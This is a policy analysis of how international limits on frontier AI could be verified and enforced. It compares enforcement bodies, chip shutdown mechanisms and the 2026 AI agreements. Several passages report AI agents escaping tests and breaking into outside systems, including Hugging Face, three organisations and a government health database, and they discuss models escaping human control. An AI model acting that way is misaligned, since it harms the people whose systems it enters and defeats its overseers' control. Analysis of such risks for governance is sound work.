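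Research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. The draft relies on interviews, employment records and auditors inside selected organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of organisations needing close attention because of their expertise and resources. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many, but would find it much harder to notice a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

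AI systems are also taking over some of this research, so tracking human researchers may reveal less. IFP, an American think tank that studies technology policy, reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028.

This also weakens the case for the draft treaty's focus on training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that just running existing models would not obviously speed up progress towards superintelligence much. By 2026 that was much less certain. In one experiment that IFP describes, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open safety problem by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. A model that can do AI research may be dangerous even if nobody trains it any further.

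Inspectors would then have to check what people use models for, as well as how much compute goes into training. Some AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, so such monitoring is possible, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete or reliable it is. Monitoring use would also reveal far more about companies and their customers than counting chips does. Inspectors could use the methods that Baker and colleagues describe to check whether a company had tested a model before releasing it widely. Those methods apply to operations that use thousands of chips for months, so they would not detect a small group misusing a copy of a model.

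### How long a working system would take to build

Governments could start whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work quickly because these checks need relatively little preparation. Reliable technical checks will take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme with monitoring devices in data centres and a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, that would analyse sensitive information without revealing it. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It describes much worse prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

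Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring inside the chips would take two to five years to develop. They add one to two years to fit the technology to existing chips, if authorities already know where those chips are. If serious work began at the end of 2026, the system would be ready between late 2029 and late 2033. Less secure versions might take only months, but a determined government might be able to defeat them.

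These estimates depend on how much effort goes into the work, which has been little so far. In 2026 IFP estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification. It wants the US government and AI companies to set up a consortium that would build test clusters and then a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Teams would also compete for prizes by making practice agreements and trying to catch one another breaking them.

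The AI Futures Project's Plan A leaves some time for this. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development in 2035. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training happens only in audited clusters. The 2029 agreement might have to start with temporary checks, but on these estimates the full system would be ready before the pause.

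If companies automate AI research by 2028, however, governments may want limits before the better tools exist. IFP expects that a reliable agreement made today would need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The MIRI draft calls for such measures, with inspectors at data centres from the beginning and chips switched off wherever inspectors cannot verify the work. Better tools would allow more of those chips to run with fewer foreign inspectors on site.

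## How violations would be judged and punished

If inspectors report that an undeclared cluster of AI chips has trained a model above a treaty's limit, there must still be a way to decide whether the evidence proves a violation and to impose a penalty. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the Executive Council would judge violations by consensus, so it could not find against the United States or China unless the accused government agreed.

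Four existing arrangements handle these jobs in other ways. Three deal with other subjects, and the EU's AI Act already applies to AI companies.

| Arrangement | Who judges | Appeal | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and UN Security Council | The IAEA's board, by vote | No court reviews the finding | The Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes |
| Financial Action Task Force | Member governments, by consensus | None, but a country can reform and leave the list | Banks, investors and national regulators |
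| Montreal Protocol | The members' yearly meeting | No standing appeal body | Each member, at its own border |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | EU courts | The Commission |

### The Security Council and the veto

The 35 governments on the IAEA's board vote on whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. The board can withdraw the agency's technical help, but only the UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions. A Council resolution fails if China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States votes against it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains.

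The IAEA's board has reported Iran to the UN Security Council twice, with very different results. After the first report, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The second report came on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the board found Iran in breach. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes new sanctions as unlikely, because Russia and China are Iran's allies and can veto them. Eight days later the two countries vetoed an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran. Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend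 UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that 11 of the Council's 15 members supported the draft.

The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing Iran. It met on 27 October after 11 members voted to adopt the agenda, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The agency's head told the meeting that inspectors had been able to draw conclusions about 179 states the year before, so disputes this serious are rare.

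The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. After a complaint, old sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, but Russia and China say they had no legal right to use it and treat the sanctions as ended, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). An AI treaty could copy this method, but a great power could still refuse to carry out sanctions it rejects.

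The Council would be a poor judge of the two countries with the most AI computing power, because both have a veto. It would also be slow, since fifteen months is longer than the year that the weaker power in Gan's model would need to catch up in secret. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) says that the permanent members agree on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but that their interests in AI diverge more. They share an interest in keeping smaller actors from threatening them, so the Council might act against a small state whose project frightened all five.

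### Lists that frighten banks

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its evaluators check a country's laws, then use 11 outcomes to judge how well those laws work in practice. The FATF cannot fine a country or order sanctions, but it puts countries with serious weaknesses on a grey list and the worst cases on a black list.

Banks then do much of the punishing. A bank that handles dirty money can face large fines at home, so it checks customers from a listed country more closely or drops them. Pakistan was on FATF's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 reforms to get off it. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but caution that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

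A list of countries with weak AI rules would need a similar threat behind it. A hospital or bank that buys an AI model has little reason to care whether the developer's country is on a list, unless its own government could fine it or a customer could sue. Lists also work badly against powerful countries. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not then put Russia on either list. FATF members decide by consensus, so a country with a few loyal allies among them has some protection.

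### A trade ban on non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. It forbids members to trade these gases with non-members, so a manufacturer can't escape the limits by moving to a country outside the treaty and exporting to members. Nobody has to prove that a non-member cheated, because everyone knows who has joined. A non-member could still trade if it showed that it was meeting the limits.

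South Korea, whose factories used the gases in products for export, joined in 1992, and eventually every country did. According to *Lessons for COP30*, the treaty has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Trade restrictions were only part of the reason, because members also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch, and chemical companies had developed substitutes.

Members are gentler with each other. In 1995 Russia told the others that it would miss the deadline for ending production of the gases. They restricted its exports of them, but they also arranged money to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. This worked because Russia mainly lacked the means to comply. The same approach would make little sense for a government that was secretly training a forbidden model to get ahead.

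A similar ban would suit AI chips better than AI models because chips, like gases, have to cross a border physically, whereas anyone can send a model over the internet. Frontier AI also has no obvious substitute, so a state would give up more by joining than it did when it replaced its refrigerant gases.

### Fines on foreign companies

A government can also act directly against foreign companies that want to sell in its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had these powers over general-purpose AI models, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that they apply wherever a company has its headquarters. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how a case can escalate:

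1. The Commission's AI Office demands documents about the model and its training.
2. If these are not enough, the Office evaluates the model itself, with help from independent experts. It can demand access to the source code.
3. The Office can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
4. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that could exceed €9 billion.

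The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. It can also avoid one by offering commitments, which the European Commission can make legally binding. The Commission says its first choice is technical talks with companies, and that it may use its stronger powers if talks are not enough.

The first big case concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a later disclosure by Anthropic that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. That would be five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

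The companies may argue that the AI Act does not apply here because it exempts research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this reading, the EU could punish a company after an escape but would have much less power to prevent one.

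The AI Office also has few staff. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Fining a company avoids accusing its government of breaking a treaty, but that government may still take offence. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

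Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would combine several of these methods. To keep its certificate, a country would have to adopt minimum safety rules and be able to enforce them. Members would block imports from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell them chips and models.

Consider an imaginary country, Arvania, with one AI company and a data centre of 5,000 chips. Its companies sell $10 billion of AI products abroad each year, $8 billion of it to certified countries. A violation might go like this:

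1. The company wants to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so it has to apply to Arvania's own regulator for a licence. The data centre needs one too, because it has more than 1,000 chips.
2. The regulator grants the licence without reading the safety evaluation, because the government wants the company to catch up with its rivals.
3. Auditors from the international organisation find that Arvania has good laws but does not enforce them. They offer to train its officials or to monitor the company on its behalf. The government refuses.
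4. The organisation withdraws Arvania's certificate.
5. Certified countries block Arvania's AI products under their own laws and stop selling it chips.

If skipping safety checks is worth $1 billion a year to Arvania, it will not want to risk $8 billion in sales to certified countries. If those sales were only $500 million, the import ban would cost Arvania less than it gained from cheating, and deterrence would depend mostly on the chip ban.

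Punishing another country usually hurts the country that does it, so each government would rather leave it to somebody else. Trager and colleagues suggest making punishment the default by requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law in order to be certified. A government that wanted to spare Arvania would then have to change its law and risk its own certificate, or persuade the other members to change the rules.

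Aviation already works in a similar way. ICAO audits countries, but each government decides whose planes to admit. Governments can act quickly under such a system, as Britain did in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai desert.

But AI is harder to stop at a border than a plane is. A carmaker in a certified country might use Arvania's model to design its brakes, and a customs officer could not tell by looking at them. Governments would need records of the AI used at each stage of production. The plan also leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so Arvania's army could train the same model without the country losing its certificate.

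The organisation would still need a fair way to judge violations. Trager and colleagues discuss giving powerful states more votes or permanent seats, since they might otherwise stay out, but this would also help those states protect themselves and their friends. A country that loses its certificate should be able to appeal to people who did not take part in the first decision, especially since the finding could cost it billions.

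### Would the trade restrictions be legal?

Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions they propose would comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which allow measures to protect life, health and essential security. A WTO panel might weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure helps to achieve it and how severely it restricts trade. It would also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI controls to pass this test if the controls reduce the risks effectively.

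An older case suggests that certifying whole countries could conflict with trade law. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. One reason was that the ban kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe equipment if the boats came from an uncertified country. The United States made its system more flexible and won a second ruling in 2001.

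A careful AI company in Arvania could make the same complaint, since it would lose customers because its regulator was careless. The international organisation could respond by letting individual companies prove that they were safe, much as the Montreal Protocol let non-members show that they met its limits. That would make the plan easier to defend in court, but it would also take some pressure off Arvania's government.

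The security exception may be narrower than it looks, because it covers only specific circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that it justified tariffs on steel, but the United States ignored the rulings. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a losing government can file an appeal that nobody will hear. Trade law would probably not stop a determined group of countries from punishing Arvania, though it might give Arvania an excuse to retaliate.

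### When the violator controls the chips

Arvania is easy to punish because it needs other countries more than they need it. If the United States lost its certificate, the remaining members would have to give up American models and any goods made with them. Washington could respond by cutting off their supply of chips. Many governments would probably drop the restrictions rather than accept these losses. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if even a few key markets left, others might follow, leaving a weaker agreement or none.

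A small country can also be hard to punish. The Netherlands has a far smaller economy than the United States, but advanced chip factories need ASML's machines. If a trade dispute led the Dutch government to stop exporting them, the countries punishing it would damage their own chip supply.

The same control makes such countries valuable members. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States all refused to supply uncertified countries, Arvania would struggle to buy advanced chips, at least until China's own industry caught up. But its existing chips would keep working. If they were H100s, all 5,000 together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

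### What research on treaties has found

Some evidence suggests that penalties matter. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of what treaties achieved and pooled the results of 82 of them. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members wanted. The review found no measurable benefit from treaties in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security.

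*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports a comparison of four features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, showed promise. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. If the same holds for AI, an agency that inspected data centres and published its findings might achieve little unless somebody was prepared to act on them.

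Some treaties may even do harm. Studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child found worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them. A government could likewise sign an AI treaty to calm its rivals while continuing a secret project.

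These results apply only imperfectly to AI. States may agree to penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, so some of the cooperation attributed to penalties may have happened anyway. The success of trade treaties also does not prove that trade sanctions would make an AI treaty work. A trade treaty gives each member a benefit, access to the others' markets, that the others can withdraw if it cheats, whereas a limit on AI requires governments to give something up.

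The review also left out treaties between only two countries, such as START, so it offers little evidence about a deal between the United States and China alone. It measured average effects, which hide individual successes like the Montreal Protocol. An average could also make an AI treaty look better than it is, because even if the treaty persuaded 19 of 20 states to stop dangerous training, the twentieth could still cause a catastrophe.

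Poirier and Hoffman report signs that treaties have less effect when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because the text has to satisfy everyone. They also found larger effects when studies measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Governments may therefore change their behaviour while negotiating, before any penalty can legally be imposed.

### Stopping a project in time

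A fine or a trade ban can deter a violation, but it does little to stop a forbidden training run that will finish within days. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Sanctions have made it poorer but have not made it give up its weapons. Sanctions would be even less useful if a dangerous model escaped human control.

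Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to unclear evidence. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, or require the owner to pause the cluster. Partial penalties are also possible. A pause is especially useful because it stops the work before anyone has proved a violation, and the owner can restart the chips if the suspicion is wrong. A week's delay might cost an innocent company a lot of money, so a fair treaty would compensate it.

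Inspectors also have to work out whom to blame. A customer may have misled the cloud company, or the government may have known about the project. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, because they would probably notice them sooner than a foreign inspector. Whether a government had reported a company promptly would then be good evidence of whether it was complicit.

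The government of the country where a training run is happening can stop it most quickly, by ordering the company to halt and cutting the power if it refuses. If that government is behind the project, other states would need some control over the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that authorities could revoke the licences that allow chips to run, or that chips could switch themselves off at a compute limit. Either method would be faster than sanctions and safer than an attack. But states would have to install it before a crisis, and it would not work on chips that a country had made or modified to avoid it.

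### Should states use force?

Scher and colleagues propose starting with ordinary pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, and disrupting the development of superintelligence if that fails. Their draft treaty would let members take "Protective Actions", which could include force, after hours or days rather than months.

The case for force is strongest when a project could kill everyone and nothing else would stop it in time. Large data centres are hard to hide and take years to replace. A credible threat to destroy one might persuade a government to shut it down without an attack. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and a government that agreed might accept a serious risk of war to prevent it.

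Iran's experience is a warning that military strikes can destroy equipment but leave inspectors knowing less about the most dangerous material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the IAEA board found Iran in breach in June 2025, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States joined the strikes. The agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of that month. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since, and its ambassador has said that the damage makes safe access impossible. The agency therefore can't verify what has happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which ABC News reports could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

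An attack on a data centre could be even less conclusive, because a copy of the model might survive elsewhere. The government under attack would have good reason to expel inspectors and hide its next cluster. The attackers might also be wrong, since a building that uses as much power as a forbidden training run may be serving ordinary customers. Under the UN Charter, states may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the veto makes authorisation unlikely in a dispute between great powers.

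Force is least practical against the countries most able to build dangerous AI. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either one's data centres could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. Attacking a weaker state would carry less risk of escalation, but a weaker state is also easier to stop by refusing it chips, if the chip-producing countries act early enough.

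## Which states would join, and on what terms

A treaty on AI binds only the states that join it. Strict rules keep reluctant states out, so a treaty that every state accepts usually demands little. Governments designing one therefore have to balance how many states join (breadth) against how much it demands of them (depth). Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, expect this problem to be severe for a powerful AI body, which would probably have to restrict its membership or give up its stricter rules.

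The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change shows that a treaty may need weaker obligations to attract wide membership. The United States had signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for rich countries, but never ratified it. The negotiators in Paris expected the US Senate to reject another treaty of that kind. They therefore let each country choose its own target and report on its progress, with few legal obligations, so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. For the same reason, they changed "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' emission cuts.

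Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, including China and India, whose emissions the Kyoto Protocol had not limited. But the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement's terms, which are looser than Kyoto's, still apply to the remaining members.

Broad membership can also slow agreement. Cihon and colleagues point out that in 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay.

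### Why enforcement suffers most

Five hypothetical states would accept demands of up to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each joins any agreement that requires no more than its maximum and then does exactly what the agreement requires. A state that stays out does nothing.

| What the agreement asks | States that join | Total effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0 |
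| 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Shared research depends mostly on total effort, so the best agreement here requires an effort of 6 and leaves two states out. The three members lose little by going ahead without them. Norms are even easier to agree on. For example, a format for reporting AI incidents requires so little that all five states may adopt it, and if one refuses, the other four can still use it.

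A limit on dangerous AI is only as strong as the limit on the least restricted capable state, so any agreement that leaves out a capable state scores 0. An agreement that includes all five capable states scores only 2, which may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

Most states could not train a frontier model. According to the UN panel's figures, an agreement between the United States and China would cover 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. A limit can therefore start with very few members, but it needs both countries, and if they are also the least willing to join, it can be only as strict as they will accept.

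### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" while leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the signatories as the European Union and 20 countries. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

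The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Call (Hindustan Times, 2026). Japan, South Korea and India are also missing from the September list, though the Call remains open to new signatures.

The Call recommends that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. It also recommends that governments coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

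The Call's most ambitious request is that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Guterres welcomed the idea. But the Call doesn't specify the thresholds or what governments should do once they have met. It also doesn't specify who would judge violations or impose penalties, so even if the UN built the whole institution, it would lack part of what enforcement requires.

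Signing required little of these governments. Few of them have a leading AI developer, and most of the testing would apply to companies from the United States and China. The Call also does not ask for a slowdown, although the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for one earlier that month.

Among the signatories, the EU has power over AI companies through its AI Act, and the Netherlands has it through ASML's chipmaking machines. Neither has promised to use that power for the institution described in the Call.

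### The Security Council hears both powers

Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting and the French foreign minister led it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes it easier to get expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

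Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position as the opposite. Chinese officials regularly ask for global rules. In November, for example, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China wanted countries to "jointly build a just and equitable global AI governance system" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026).

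The two positions may be closer in practice than they sound. China had not signed the Call either, although signing would have committed it only to exploring a UN institution. A government can favour global governance and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Washington objects to global governance but not to every agreement, and it soon reached one with Beijing.

### What the United States and China agreed

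After Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington on 25 September, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the smaller steps were important.

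The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power station's computers, China might think the US government had attacked it. An American official could call at once to explain, and the company could help stop the agents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would now reassure the other in such a case.

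This agreement is very shallow, because neither country has to give up any AI or let anybody inspect a laboratory. Even so, it left basic questions open, such as what counts as an incident and who would answer the call at each end.

The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to use a summit in Shenzhen that month to work out how they would warn each other and to compare ways of testing models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The talks therefore do not appear to have put the channel into operation.

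The United States had also tightened its restrictions on AI chips days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened to respond. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the restrictions as a test of the two countries' improved relations.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because Trump is confident the United States is ahead. If so, the talks could become harder as China catches up. In Gan's model, that is also when the two sides have the least time to respond to cheating.

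### An American group and a Chinese organisation

Both powers were gathering partners while they talked to each other. On 15 November the US State Department announced that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. The nine are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

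The United States and nine other countries promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks that the AI industry needs. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reports that they also plan a joint working group on subjects including AI safety and resilience.

Pax Silica controls what outsiders can get and does not limit what its members build, which makes it attractive to a government that wants American technology. Its work against smuggling could help a later treaty, because smuggled chips are among the hardest for inspectors to find. But a treaty would need China's trust, and China objected to the Pax Silica declaration as the work of a closed and exclusive group.

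Ministers and officials from 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The 29 included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. None was a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

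According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), the organisation covers only civilian AI. Its functions include building members' skills, encouraging open-source AI, and bringing national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. They do not include inspecting developers or punishing violations. Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no conditions for membership.

WAICO's council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 could hold a meeting, and 18 could carry a decision if all 26 voted. The organisation could therefore act despite some opposition, though a member that disliked a decision could leave with a year's notice.

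The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature had approved ratification by 9 November, and Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's decree and names no third state that has ratified. WAICO may therefore not legally exist yet, although its members have already held a summit in Beijing. Magliveras worries that if few others ratify, WAICO will start as little more than an arrangement between two states.

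| Agreement | Who joined | What they agreed | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the EU | To seek testing and common standards, and explore a UN institution | Open to new signatures |
| US-China agreement | United States and China | To exchange views and warn each other of incidents | Channel apparently not operating |
| Pax Silica declaration | United States and nine partners | To protect AI technology and supply chains | Working group planned |
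| WAICO agreement | 38 founding members | To cooperate, build skills and align rules | Possibly not in force |

None of the four requires a member to stop building anything, so they provide little evidence about how many states would accept a strict limit. They do suggest that states also stay out for other reasons. The Call requires very little of its members, yet the United States and China both stayed out. An agreement's sponsor seems to matter as well as its content. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO before the Shenzhen summit. An American president would have political reasons to refuse even if membership imposed no burden.

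The countries have not split into two closed camps. Among the Call's signatories, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed the WAICO agreement, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed the Pax Silica declaration. Governments with ties to both powers can carry proposals between them, but they have reason to avoid any agreement that would make them choose one power over the other.

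### What could persuade reluctant states

A state may accept a stricter agreement if it gets enough in return. In the five-state example, a benefit worth 4 to the least willing state and 2 to the next would bring all five into an agreement that requires an effort of 6 from each. The total effort would then be 30, and the weakest effort would be 6 instead of 2.

The best-known bargain of this kind is the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they can develop nuclear energy and get help with it, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. The bargain therefore failed to attract some of the states whose restraint mattered most.

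In a similar bargain for AI, most states would agree not to train the most dangerous models in return for access to safe, advanced AI. The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues propose could provide that access to states that accepted safety rules.

The main objection is that sharing AI could spread dangerous capabilities. Nuclear history gives it some support. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. How far the objection applies to AI depends on what the supplier shares.

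| Offer | Can the supplier take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Users may get help with cyberattacks or weapons |
| Computing time in a foreign data centre | Yes, at once | A customer may hide the purpose of its work |
| AI chips | No, only future deliveries | The chips still work if the state breaks the agreement |
| A copy of the model's weights | No | Anyone who has the copy can remove its safeguards |
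| Training for regulators | Partly, since the skills remain | Small |

Offering states access to models over the internet is much safer than giving them chips or weights, because the supplier can watch for misuse and cut off a state that cheats. But the supplier's power to cut off access also makes the offer less attractive. A government that remembers the American ban on foreign use of Mythos and Fable 5 may not want its hospitals to depend on a promise of American access. The Collaborative could reduce this problem by hosting its models in several countries and promising to cut off a member only after an independent finding that it had broken the rules.

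The states most likely to misuse the Collaborative's systems may also be the ones that other states most want to limit. Offering them only narrow systems, such as tools for medicine or farming, would be safer, but probably wouldn't persuade a government to give up a military advantage it hopes to gain.

China already offers some benefits. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the other 37 founding members of WAICO shared them all equally, each would get about 27 a year. This could matter to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but some members want much more. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the Beijing summit asked for affordable access to models and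 computing power.

WAICO sets no conditions for membership, so states receive its benefits for joining, whether or not they limit their AI. This may help China gain influence over standards. To support a limit on dangerous AI, WAICO would have to make its help depend on inspections, and some members might then lose interest.

Help with regulation is the cheapest offer, and it suits states that want to comply but lack the staff or laws to do so. It will not persuade a government that fears a rival's AI. That government might want a security assurance, such as a promise that allies would defend it against AI-driven cyberattacks or share their best defensive tools. Such promises can fail. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

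None of these offers would do much for the United States and China, which have their own models and regulators. The main benefit each can offer the other is restraint that the other can verify. The United States could also relax its chip restrictions in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. That would give China a substantial reason to agree. But China would keep the chips if the deal collapsed, so the United States would probably want to release them in stages.

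### Where to start

A US-China deal would cover most of the world's AI computing power. With only two parties, each could shape the text around its own concerns, and each has the means to monitor the other. If they agreed on limits, they could press other states to join, for example by restricting trade with non-members. Their joint control of the technology would also make it harder for those states to refuse.

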